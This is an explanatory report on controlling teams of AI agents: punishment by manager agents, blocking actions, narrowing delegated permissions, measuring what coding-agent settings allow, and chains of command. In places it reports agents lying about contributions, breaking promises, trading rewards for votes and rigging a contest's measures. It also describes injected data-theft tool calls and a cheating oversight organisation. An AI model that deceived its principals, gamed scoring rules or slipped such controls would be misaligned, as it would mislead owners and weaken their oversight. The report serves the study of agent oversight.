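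Concentrating punishment in one agent's hands also removes the incentive to leave the expense of punishing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains that this incentive arises when any agent can pay to punish any other. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises experiments with this kind of punishment. Conventional language models sustained contributions of 69% to 94%, but the reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering, sustained only 27% to 63%. In 30 runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents designing their own rules never proposed that members should pay to punish each other. An overseer or the simulation itself would impose the penalties they proposed.

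In six of the groups run by Seyedin and colleagues, a permanent manager running one model supervised four workers running another. The results list no punishments or rewards in any of these groups. Where the workers always contributed, the threat of punishment may have been enough. But workers running Qwen contributed nothing 5% to 9% of the time, and their managers apparently didn't punish them for it.

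### Punishment or conversation?

Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Several of these models were old by late 2026 (GPT-4o dates from May 2024). Most groups consisted of five copies of one model. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own earnings.

The paper's most striking claim is that Grok refused to cooperate on its own but cooperated fully once a manager could punish it. Its cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100%. However, the groups at 16% had no manager and could not communicate, while the groups at 100% had a manager and could exchange public and private messages. In a separate experiment without managers, communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95%, so punishment can account for at most the last 5 percentage points.

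The cooperation rate is also crude, because it counts any contribution above zero, so a team in which every agent gives one token scores 100%. Claude and GPT-4o scored about 100% without a manager or communication, but gave only about half their tokens. The average contribution, out of 20 tokens, is more informative. The last column of the table comes from groups whose elected managers paid 3 tokens per round to hold the post.

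| Model | No communication, no manager | Communication, no manager | Communication and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.7 | Not reported |

By this measure, Grok contributed no more with a manager than without one. GPT-4o contributed considerably more, Gemini slightly more, and Claude less.

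Even these differences are uncertain, because each figure comes from a handful of games. Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition with no communication and no manager twice, and the results differed widely. Grok cooperated 16% of the time in one set of games and 4.5% in the other, DeepSeek 64% and 97%, and Gemini 96% and 55.5%.

The best evidence that a manager helps comes from groups that mixed five of the six models and let them communicate. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the mix that excluded Qwen still reached 99.5%, but the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%. When Qwen and Grok were both present without a manager, their contributions sank towards zero by the 20th round. However, four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen agent contributing almost fully without a manager. A manager may therefore be most useful for stopping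 a gradual decline in a team with more than one free-rider, although the groups without managers played only two games each.

### Fixed, rotating and elected managers

Seyedin and colleagues compared managers who kept the post for the whole game, managers who took turns, and managers the agents elected every five rounds. They report that fixed managers were the most effective and rotating managers the least. Grok cooperated fully under all three kinds of manager. Qwen's cooperation rate ranged from 56% to 76%, but it had reached 62% with communication alone, so its managers may have made no difference.

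The earnings do not match this ranking of the three systems. Only groups running Grok earned the most under fixed managers and the least under rotating ones, and GPT-4o's groups earned the most under rotating managers. The earnings figures are also doubtful, because Claude's groups are listed as gaining up to 340 tokens per agent over 20 rounds, which is more than the possible maximum of 320 (240 from full contributions and 80 from rewards).

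Qwen workers cooperated more when another model was in charge, reaching 91% to 95% under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, compared with at most 76% under a Qwen manager. This comparison suggests that both the workers' model and the manager's affect cooperation, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that it depends on the workers' model and not the manager's. Contributions varied even more. Groups with Qwen workers averaged 19.0 tokens under Grok and 13.4 under GPT-4o.

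Elections seldom removed a manager. In groups running a single model, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, challengers won 4 of 48, with Grok and Claude replacing each other as manager. Voters often split their support among several challengers, so the incumbent could win with only the largest share.

Seyedin and colleagues treat this as a failure of democracy, but the agents may have had little reason to vote for change. In a single-model group, every challenger runs the same model as the incumbent. In the mixed groups, cooperation was already close to 100%. A fairer test would be to give the group a manager that punishes contributors or spares free-riders and see whether the voters remove it.

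### What sanctions add to a title

Measuring the effect of sanctions requires comparing a manager that can punish and reward with one that can't. None of the Hierarchical Game's twelve experiments does this. The mixed groups come closest, but removing their manager also removed the elections, the campaign speeches and the agent that could see every contribution.

Leaders may achieve a good deal without the power to punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest from a shared stock that regrew after each cycle but could run out. Leaders proposed a policy, saw how much each agent had taken and opened the discussion, but had no formal power to punish. Groups with elected leaders scored 55.4% higher on social welfare than groups without leaders, and their stock lasted more than twice as long.

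Part of this gain probably came from the groups' members rather than the leadership, because the groups with elections included four candidates with assigned personalities, many of them unselfish, who also harvested. A selfish leader could be worse than none. With GPT-4o, groups scored 101 under a permanent competitive leader, 118 without a leader, and 221 under a permanent leader who cared about the group.

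Sanctions should therefore add least when workers already agree with the policy and only need to coordinate. They should add more when a worker still gains by breaking an agreement everyone has heard, as Qwen did. In groups with communication but no manager, Qwen overstated its contribution in about 20% of the messages that promised one. It kept making false promises under managers, so a manager that can see actual contributions has an advantage over one that relies on what workers say.

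Preventing a violation may work better than punishing it. In the 18-agent marketplace described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed costly punishment and a court for complaints.

### How sanctions corrupt the manager

A manager can also use rewards to keep its post. Suppose it earns a salary of 5 tokens per round, or 25 over a five-round term. It could promise two workers one reward token each per round in return for their votes. It would spend 10 tokens over the term, and each supporter would receive 15 because rewards triple in value. With its own vote, the manager would have three of the five votes and keep 15 tokens of its salary. Without a salary, it would lose 10 tokens on the same deal.

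Seyedin and colleagues found more private deal-making when the post carried this salary. Offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round) rose from 12 to 26 for Qwen and from 20 to 23.8 for Claude. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no offers before, made 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 respectively. GPT-4o still made none.

Not all of these offers were corrupt. In one published example, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, which involves no vote and could help the group. In another, Claude asks for a vote but promises to reward agents that cooperate, which is what a good manager should do. The parties fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

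In one version of the game, an agent that lost tokens to punishment did not learn who had taken them or why. Claude broke 2% of its promises in this version, GPT-4o 2.4% and Grok 4.3%, while all three broke none when everyone saw each punishment and the manager's reason for it. Qwen broke about 21% in both. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that honest models begin to cheat when punishment is anonymous, but they also advise caution about differences of a few percentage points, and these changes are small for so few games. Publishing the reasons is still sensible, because otherwise a worker cannot learn which behaviour to change and the owner cannot tell whether a penalty was fair.

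An agent that sets the standard for rewards can also abuse that power. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment with rival software projects in which some agents settled the dispute by holding a performance contest. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured its own program. A manager agent that both writes the scoring rules and is scored under them has the same opportunity.

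Much depends on how much the powerful agent can take. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, so they could safely take a total of $60 each round. In some games, one agent moved last and saw what the others had taken. A "boss" in this position could take up to $30, the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that remained.

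Groups of GPT-5 agents kept the fund going for all 12 rounds in each of five games when the agents were equals, and they did the same under a boss. Under a king, the fund collapsed every time, after about four rounds on average. GPT-4o's groups survived under both a boss and a king. Neither the boss nor the king could give orders or punish anyone, so these games test control over resources rather than authority. Still, they suggest that the shop owner should limit how many points the manager can take from a worker in a day instead of relying on the manager's restraint.

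## Permissions and what each agent can in fact do

The owner of the kitchenware shop can also limit the refund agent by blocking some of its actions. For example, the payment software rejects refunds above $100 unless the owner has approved them. Researchers who study rules for software agents call this regimentation, which *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines as making bad behaviour impossible. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the action possible and responds afterwards, for example by lowering the agent's score.

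### Prevention and punishment compared

*Guardrails Between Agents* compared the two in a simulated town, where ten agents, all running one Grok model, lived for three simulated days per run. They had 39 tools, including four for crimes (punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings). The table gives totals over five runs of each version. One agent, Anchor, was asked in its profile to stir up conflict, including through physical confrontations.

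| Response to crime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, if a report is proved (7% to 49% chance, depending on the crime) | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with certain proof of every reported crime | 260 | 9 |
| The software refuses the crime | 0 | 0 |

The zero was almost guaranteed, because the software refused every call to a crime tool. The researchers also helped design that system. The results for punishment are more informative. Punishment may have deterred the other agents, especially when proof was certain, but it did not stop Anchor, which treated reports as further conflict in its reasoning. The test of punishment was weak, since agents had to go to a police station to report a crime and seldom did. In a follow-up, they could report from anywhere, and the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was still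 only one simulated hour. Anchor received almost all of those punishments, so this finding is mostly about one agent.

Preventing crime isn't enough to make a group of agents successful. In an earlier set of runs, one of three towns with no crime collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

Regimentation lets an owner predict some things even after changing the model. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement, where a ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones with a reason. In one experiment, they gave the inhabitants false information. Those who believed it made 5,455 futile attempts, and the ledger refused them all. In another, a language model replaced the inhabitants' programmed minds. All 2,581 of its claims to have completed a duty were true, so the ledger had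 no false ones to catch. No agent in these experiments tried to defeat the ledger. The futile attempts also show that an agent can waste effort on acts that a barrier blocks.

*Governing Governance* names two drawbacks of regimentation. The designer must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier allows no exceptions, even for a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. The shop's payment software can check an amount and an approval, but not whether a reply to a customer is honest. If the owner is ill on the day a customer is due $150, the software holds back a payment that everyone would want to make. Regimentation therefore works best for actions that software can detect and that are hard to undo.

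### Removing no more than necessary

Each time the owner removes an action, the agent may also lose some useful discretion. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) shows how to restrict an agent as little as possible. The supervisor is a program that blocks some of the agent's actions but, unlike a manager agent, sets no tasks. It uses a description of everything the agent could do and a specification of acceptable behaviour.

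The supervisor cannot block some events, which are called uncontrollable. In one example, an agent must take an express parcel from a warehouse to a café without delay. One route leads through a junction where bad weather or road maintenance may hold up the parcel. The supervisor cannot block the weather, so it blocks the road to that junction, although taking that road breaks no rule in itself. The other route ends with a choice of two roads, which the supervisor leaves to the agent.

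A run is a complete sequence of actions. A set of permitted runs is *controllable* if, whenever an uncontrollable event could come next in one of them, the set also contains a run that continues with that event. The *maximally permissive supervisor* permits every run that belongs to at least one controllable set of acceptable runs. Banihashemi and colleagues report that this supervisor always exists, is unique, and permits the largest possible set of runs. However, it may permit nothing if the agent has no safe way to proceed.

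In the shop, suppose a refund involves three steps: the reviewer checks the case, the refund agent queues the payment at the bank, and the refund agent sends the reply. The steps can come in six orders. The owner's rule is that no money may leave before the check. Once a payment is in the queue, the bank may make it at any moment, so the supervisor has to block queueing until the check is complete. Three orders remain:

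- check, queue, reply
- check, reply, queue
- reply, check, queue

A manager that required the first order would also follow the owner's rule, but it would rule out the other two for no reason the owner has given. The weakness of a maximally permissive supervisor is that it leaves every gap in its specification open. In the last order, for example, the reply goes out before the reviewer has seen it, because the owner's rule covers only money.

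Managers usually think in larger steps, such as "refund this customer". Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a designer can first work out the supervisor for the large steps and then fill in the details of each one separately. The resulting supervisor permits exactly the same runs as one found by searching through all the small steps, and finding it takes much less computing.

Planning in large steps works only if control over those steps matches control over the small steps that make them up. Suppose "refund to the card" and "refund as store credit" both begin with the same request to a payment company, which then decides between them. The manager cannot allow one and forbid the other, so a plan that treats them as separate choices would fail.

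The method also needs a complete description of what the agent can do. That is realistic for a refund agent with a few tools, but not for a coding agent that can write and run new programs.

### Limiting tools by role

A simpler method is to give each worker only the tools its role needs. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system that can do this, in which a supervisor agent plans the work and assigns steps to workers. In Strict Mode, meant for production, the software restricts each worker's tools by role, so a worker that searches the literature cannot start resource-intensive simulations of how molecules bind to proteins. In Permissive Mode, meant for debugging, every worker has every tool.

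Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right with the larger of two models, while an earlier system called Biomni got 20. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and Biomni got 23. Cao and colleagues do not compare the two modes, so these scores are not evidence that restricting tools helped. They report that the worker in charge of computation has great difficulty choosing among very many tools, which is a reason to expect some benefit from a shorter list.

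A list of tools does not show what a worker can achieve with them, because one tool may have many uses and several tools may produce the same result.

### Measuring what a team can bring about

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures results instead of tools. It uses "authority" to mean what participants can bring about under a system's settings, which is closer to ability than to the authority of a role. It starts with a list of outcomes and finds the minimal groups that can bring about each one. A group is minimal if removing any member would leave the rest unable to bring about the outcome.

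Suppose the shop's payment software requires the reviewer's approval for every refund, and the owner's as well above $100. A list of four outcomes might look like this:

| Outcome | Minimal group | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase | Refund agent | 1 |
| Refund $60 | Refund agent and reviewer | 2 |
| Refund $150 | Refund agent, reviewer and owner | 3 |
| Erase a purchase record | None | None |

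Chen and colleagues define three measures:

- **System Authority** is the share of outcomes the system can bring about, here 3/4 = 0.75.
- **Authority Separation** is the average number of participants that a possible outcome requires, here (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.
- **Principal Authority** is the score of one participant, or "principal". For each outcome, the participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if there is no such group. The score is the average over all outcomes.

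The refund agent's score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or about 0.46. The reviewer scores 0.21 and the owner 0.08.

The manager agent scores 0, although the refund agent is required to follow its orders. The payment software doesn't require the manager's approval, and Chen and colleagues normally count delegation as preparation. If the refund agent pays whomever the manager names, the manager may in practice decide where the money goes. The score measures what each participant could do and leaves out whose instructions it follows.

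### What the settings of coding agents change

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Their list has 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project folder. They studied the source code and ran tests in simulated environments with made-up data.

When Codex asks the user for approval, its main assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 only with the user. The other 2 are impossible. Its Principal Authority is therefore:

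(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The user scores (279/2)/599 = 0.233. With Full Access, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone and scores 1. Full Access added only 2 outcomes to what Codex could do. Its main effect was to let the assistant act without a second participant, which raised the share of outcomes it could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Authority Separation | Main assistant's score |
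|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by user or by AI reviewer | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
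| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI reviewer | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan with AI reviewer | 76 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, but it left the same 537 outcomes possible as the normal Build mode, and a single participant could produce each one. Switching to Plan for safety therefore changes how the agent works without limiting what it could do. In Gemini CLI, the planning mode cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76, so settings with the same name can have very different effects in different products.

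Adding an AI reviewer to Gemini CLI removed no outcomes, but most then needed one more participant. In Codex, the AI reviewer can also act for itself, so an owner who appoints one has another capable agent to govern. The reviewer can bring about 134 outcomes alone, for a score of 0.457, about twice the human user's.

These figures describe what is possible and don't account for how likely it is. Every outcome counts equally, so reading a harmless file has the same weight as leaking a password. A reviewer who approves everything also counts as much as a careful one, although Chen and colleagues note that people accept most requests for permission. If Chen and colleagues overlooked a way to reach some outcome, the system can do more than the figures show, or needs fewer participants to do it.

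### Extra agents as copies or as checks

An agent added to a team may be able to act alone, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication, or it may be one more agent whose participation the team needs, which they call authority separation.

The agents that coding assistants created were often copies in this sense. In Codex, a created assistant had the same permissions and the same score as the main one. In OpenCode, even the agent for exploring code could cause all 537 outcomes on its own. In Gemini CLI, the general-purpose helper matched the main assistant, but the investigator scored at most 0.115 and the help agent scored 0.

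A second copy of the shop's refund agent would also score 0.46, and the first copy's score would not change. Each refund would still need the same number of participants. Running twenty copies instead of one would add nineteen agents that could start a bad refund, without adding a check on any of them.

### Who can hold up the work

An agent can also have power because the others cannot finish the work without it. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues compare four ways to measure an agent's share of this power.

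One of their examples fits the refund team. Suppose a refund requires looking up the purchase, which either of two refund agents can do, and checking the customer's photograph, which only the reviewer can do. Any of the three can do the remaining steps. A group can then complete the refund if it includes the reviewer and at least one refund agent.

- The **Shapley–Shubik index** imagines the agents joining one by one in random order and counts how often each one's arrival makes the group able to finish. This is the reviewer in four of the six possible orders and each refund agent in one, so the shares are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.
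- The **Banzhaf index** counts the groups that can finish only once the agent joins. The reviewer completes three such groups and each refund agent completes one, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- The **usability index** gives credit for each step an agent can perform, divided among all the agents that can perform it. The reviewer gets 0.40 and each refund agent 0.30.
- The **gatekeeper index** gives credit for the later steps that depend on an agent's own. It gives all three agents 0.33, so it misses the reviewer's hold over the work.

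The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices identify bottlenecks best, but calculating them requires checking every possible group of agents. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, so Marino and colleagues consider the indices unsuitable for large organisations.

These shares measure something different from Principal Authority. If any one of twenty refund agents can pay a customer alone, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each agent a share of 1/20, while each agent's Principal Authority for that outcome is 1. No single agent can hold up the payment, but any of them can send the money to the wrong person, so an owner needs the index to assess delays and Principal Authority to assess the risk of bad payments.

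### Narrowing permissions at each step

One way to stop permissions from multiplying is to narrow them each time an agent delegates a task. Security researchers call this attenuation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval agent that is assigned the subtask "summarize" and should not inherit permission to change the data.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) turns this into a calculation. Each agent has a scope, which lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use. When an agent delegates, software outside the agents calculates the new agent's scope, which contains only what appears in both the first agent's scope and the scope of the new agent's role. Suppose the manager's scope and the refund agent's role both allow looking up purchases, drafting replies and paying refunds. The manager may also read sales reports,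 and the refund agent's role also allows editing customer accounts. The refund agent receives only the three shared permissions. It cannot edit accounts, because the manager had no such permission to pass on.

The overlap between two lists contains only what is on both, so a scope can shrink or stay the same at each step but never grow. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar theorem, provided software verifies the credential at every step. The checks can be fast. The paper cites a test on 5,400 generated chains of delegation in which each step took about 0.22 milliseconds.

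A drawback of strict narrowing is that a manager must hold every permission its workers need. If only the refund agent can use the payment system now, the owner would have to give the manager access too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions" that govern what an agent may grant to others. With these, the owner might let the manager grant access to the payment system but not use it. The manager could still order a payment from any worker it had given access.

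Narrow permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read the customer list and send emails could email the list to a stranger. Muruaga therefore adds forbidden combinations to each scope, and these accumulate as the task passes down the chain. The software records each agent's earlier actions and blocks any new action that would complete a forbidden combination.

To test this without relying on a model's good judgment, Muruaga inserted harmful tool calls directly into agents' runs. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. But the protection also reduced the share of proper tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. It covers only the combinations that someone has thought to forbid.

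### Credentials that record who delegated what

The payment system has to check which permissions the refund agent has received and who granted them. Software usually does this with a token, a digital credential that the agent presents with its request. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting programs act on a user's behalf, can already record a chain of agents in a token. But according to *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026), this record omits the limits applied at each step, and the delegating agent does not confirm the record. The shop's records could show that the manager delegated to the refund agent but not that the manager set a $60 limit.

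*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the values it may enter. Any holder can make a narrower token from its own, but not a broader one. A manager with a token for refunds of up to $100 could give the refund agent one that covers only $60 for the customer with the cracked kettle. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes tokens with limits on scope, amount and time. The payment system could trace such a token back to its trusted source without contacting a central server.

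Independent checks are especially useful when agents belong to different organisations. In another experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents from three organisations shared a town, and one organisation ran the software that checked their actions. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

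These token designs are still drafts. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) refers to several dozen proposals on agents' identity or delegation, and is itself a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The paper says no standard yet defines a permanent record of which agent used whose credential, for what purpose and through which chain of delegation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was also at an early stage in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues published the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

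Withdrawing a permission is harder than narrowing it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a worker may continue after the agent above it has changed the plan, and that a queued action may outlast its approval. A payment system that checks tokens without contacting anyone cannot detect that the owner has cancelled one. The owner can limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire within minutes, or by having the system request confirmation just before it pays.

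## The shape of the chain of command

The shop's refund agent and reviewer both take orders from one manager agent. A larger team can arrange its lines of command in many ways without changing any agent's permissions. To compare these arrangements, researchers treat an organisation as a directed graph, in which each point is a role and an arrow from one role to another means the first can give the second binding orders.

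Suppose the shop adds a lookup agent, which finds purchases. Four roles could then form any of these shapes:

- a star: manager → refund agent, manager → reviewer, manager → lookup agent
- a chain: manager → deputy → refund agent → lookup agent
- two managers, each with an arrow to the refund agent and an arrow to the lookup agent

An organisation has a single top if exactly one role has no superior and arrows lead from it, directly or through other roles, to all the rest. The star and the chain both have a single top, and they also have unity of command, because no role takes orders from more than one superior. An organisation's depth is the number of arrows on its longest path, which is 1 for the star and 3 for the chain. The manager has three direct subordinates in the star and one in the chain.

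Unity of command, in which each agent has exactly one superior, doesn't guarantee that one agent is in charge of the rest. The manager might command the deputy, the deputy the reviewer, and the reviewer the manager. *On authority distributions in organizations* (Hu and Shapley, 2003) calls it "mutiny" when the members a player controls can control that player.

### Orders that skip a level

The manager in the chain may not be able to give orders directly to the lookup agent. Grossi and colleagues asked in 2005 whether A has authority over C when A has authority over B and B has authority over C. If this always holds, the relation is transitive. Power links in their logic need not be transitive, so the manager's order binds the lookup agent only if the designer has added a link between them. Otherwise the order has to pass through the deputy and the refund agent.

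If all authority carried down the chain, the lookup agent would have three superiors and the chain would lose its unity of command. But if authority reached only the next level, an urgent order to stop would need three handoffs to reach the lookup agent, and one faulty deputy could block it. A designer could let only stop orders skip levels, so that the two higher superiors could not contradict each other.

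### Two superiors over one worker

In the third shape, the refund agent can receive conflicting orders. The first manager might tell it to pay $60 for the cracked kettle, while the second, which suspects fraud, tells it to pay the customer nothing.

Hu and Shapley give the example of a private who may have to obey a sergeant, a captain and a colonel, and say the colonel should have control when their orders conflict. In a smaller example that explains why, player 1 can command players 2 and 3, and player 2 can also command player 3. Both superiors have the same direct power over player 3, but player 1 can dictate what player 2 orders and so decides what player 3 does. In the shop, the owner could settle the managers' dispute if both answer to the owner and the refund agent stops to ask. If the managers have no common superior, the outcome depends on which message the refund agent's model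 happens to follow, and the owner cannot work that out from the chart.

The second manager is useful when the first one fails. If each is out of action 5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a refund agent has no manager to give it orders 5% of the time with one manager and 0.25% of the time with two. As with monitors, the gain is smaller if both managers depend on the same model or online service.

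Ranking the managers gives the shop most of this protection without the conflicts. For example, the refund agent could follow the second manager's orders only after the first has failed to answer for ten minutes, so that it has one superior at any moment. Ordinary software should do the timing, because both managers could issue orders if they disagreed about whether the ten minutes were up.

### Measuring robustness, flexibility and efficiency

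Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, in *Structural Aspects of the Evaluation of Agent Organizations*, put numbers on such differences. They treat each agent's position as a separate role, so twenty copies of the refund agent count as twenty roles. For *n* roles joined by *L* links, four of their measures are:

- Completeness = *L* / *n*(*n* − 1), the share of all possible links that exist.
- Economy = 1 − (*L* − (*n* − 1)) / (*n*(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 1)). It equals 1 when there are *n* − 1 links, the fewest that can hold *n* roles together, and falls as links are added.
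- Univocity is the share of roles with at most one superior.
- Flatness is 1 minus the share of roles that both give and receive orders.

The three shapes for the shop score as follows.

| Shape | Links | Completeness | Economy | Univocity | Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two managers | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1 |

The same formulas apply to coordination links (which role informs which) and control links (which role monitors which). Other measures compare two kinds of link. One is the share of subordinate roles that another role monitors. In an eight-role example, five roles take orders and one of them has no monitor, so the share is 4/5 and the organisation is unsound.

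Grossi and colleagues then argue for the values that would make an organisation robust (able to keep working when parts fail), flexible (able to cope with new tasks) or efficient (sparing in its use of resources). The table gives some of these target values. A dash means they set no target.

| Measure | Robust | Flexible | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univocity of command | 0 | – | 1 |
| Connectedness of command (1 if lines of command join all roles) | – | 0 | 1 |
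| Economy of communication | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of order-giving roles that have a monitor | 1 | 1 | – |

A robust chain of command needs spare superiors and channels, so that another link can replace a broken one. To be flexible, it needs wide communication and little fixed command, because a new kind of task can otherwise get stuck with a manager that doesn't know where to send it, even if a worker further down could do it. The most efficient structure is a tree of command in which information and monitoring follow the same lines as orders.

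No structure can meet all these targets, because economy of communication cannot be both 0 and 1. Grossi and colleagues suggest a compromise for organisations that face frequent change and cannot reorganise. In a stable environment, the designer should decide which property matters most. The kitchenware shop handles many similar refunds, so a star would suit it until an outage cost more than a second manager.

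The targets come from argument, not experiments. The measures also weight every link equally, so adding a second manager improves the robustness score by the same amount whether it runs on a different model or shares all the first one's faults.

### Authority after indirect command

Hu and Shapley devised command games to calculate how much authority each role has once its superiors' superiors are counted, which a chart of direct links does not show. *Measuring influence in command games* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2009) defines a *boss set* for an agent as a group that the agent must obey, whatever its own judgment, and an *approval set* as a group whose consent is enough to let the agent act if it wishes. A *free agent* has no boss and needs no approval.

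Each agent has its own command game, which lists the groups that can determine what it does. The Shapley–Shubik index, described earlier as a way to find bottlenecks, divides the power over that agent among the members. Let P(*j*, *k*) be *k*'s share of the power over *j*. The authority of each member, π, must then satisfy:

π<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> π<sub>*j*</sub> P(*j*, *k*)

An agent's authority is the sum of its shares of power over all the members, each weighted by that member's own authority. An agent therefore gains no authority by controlling another agent that has none.

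Take a pure chain, owner → manager → refund agent, with the owner as a free agent.

| Power over | Owner's share | Manager's share | Refund agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The refund agent has no power over any member, so its authority is 0. The manager has power only over the refund agent, so its authority is 1 × 0 = 0. The owner has all the authority, although the manager gives the refund agent every order it receives.

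Suppose the refund agent acts only when the manager and an independent reviewer agree. If the members join in random order, whichever of the two comes later is decisive. Each is later half the time, so each has half of the direct power over the refund agent. The shares are the same if either can command the refund agent alone, because whichever comes first is then decisive. So an owner cannot use the shares to distinguish a team that stops when its superiors disagree from one that receives contradictory orders.

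If the manager and the reviewer are both free agents, the equation no longer has a unique solution. The refund agent's authority is 0, and the equation requires only that the manager's and the reviewer's authority each equal itself, so a 50% split satisfies it, but so does 90% and 10%. Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics*, study a more general version of the measure. They call a group autonomous if no outsider affects its members' final opinions. If there is only one smallest autonomous group, the solution is unique and everyone outside that group has zero authority. With two separate groups, they see no meaningful way to compare a member of one with a member of the other. Putting the owner above both the manager and the reviewer makes the solution unique again and gives the owner all the authority.

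The check works only if the reviewer is independent. In the shop as first described, the reviewer answers to the manager. Hu and Shapley trace indirect command by finding the members a group can command, adding them to the group and repeating until the group stops growing. Starting with the manager alone, this procedure adds the reviewer, whom the manager commands, and then the refund agent, whom the two command together. The manager can therefore supply both approvals itself, so requiring two agents to agree gives no protection.

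An agent can also have a veto that the long-run figures don't show. If the refund agent may refuse, a payment needs all three agents, and the refund agent's share of the power over its own actions rises from 0 to 1/3. It can then block every payment, but its long-run authority is still 0 because no other member's actions depend on its consent.

Hu and Shapley assume that every member strictly obeys its command game, but they acknowledge that a company's managers may hide information from its owners. Their calculation also assumes that an order reaches the bottom of the chain unchanged.

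### What each level loses

The economist Oliver Williamson dropped that second assumption in a 1967 model of why firms cannot grow without limit. In the model, each level of a hierarchy carries out only part of what the level above intended, and the losses compound. If each level transmits 90% of the intent, 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, remains after five levels.

Giving each manager fewer subordinates means adding more levels of management. The table shows four ways to command 64 workers when each level transmits 90% of what it receives.

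| Subordinates per manager | Levels below the top | Managers | Intent that reaches the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 81% |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 53% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of AI agents. A 3% loss at each handoff compounds to 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every handoff loses the same share, independently of the others.

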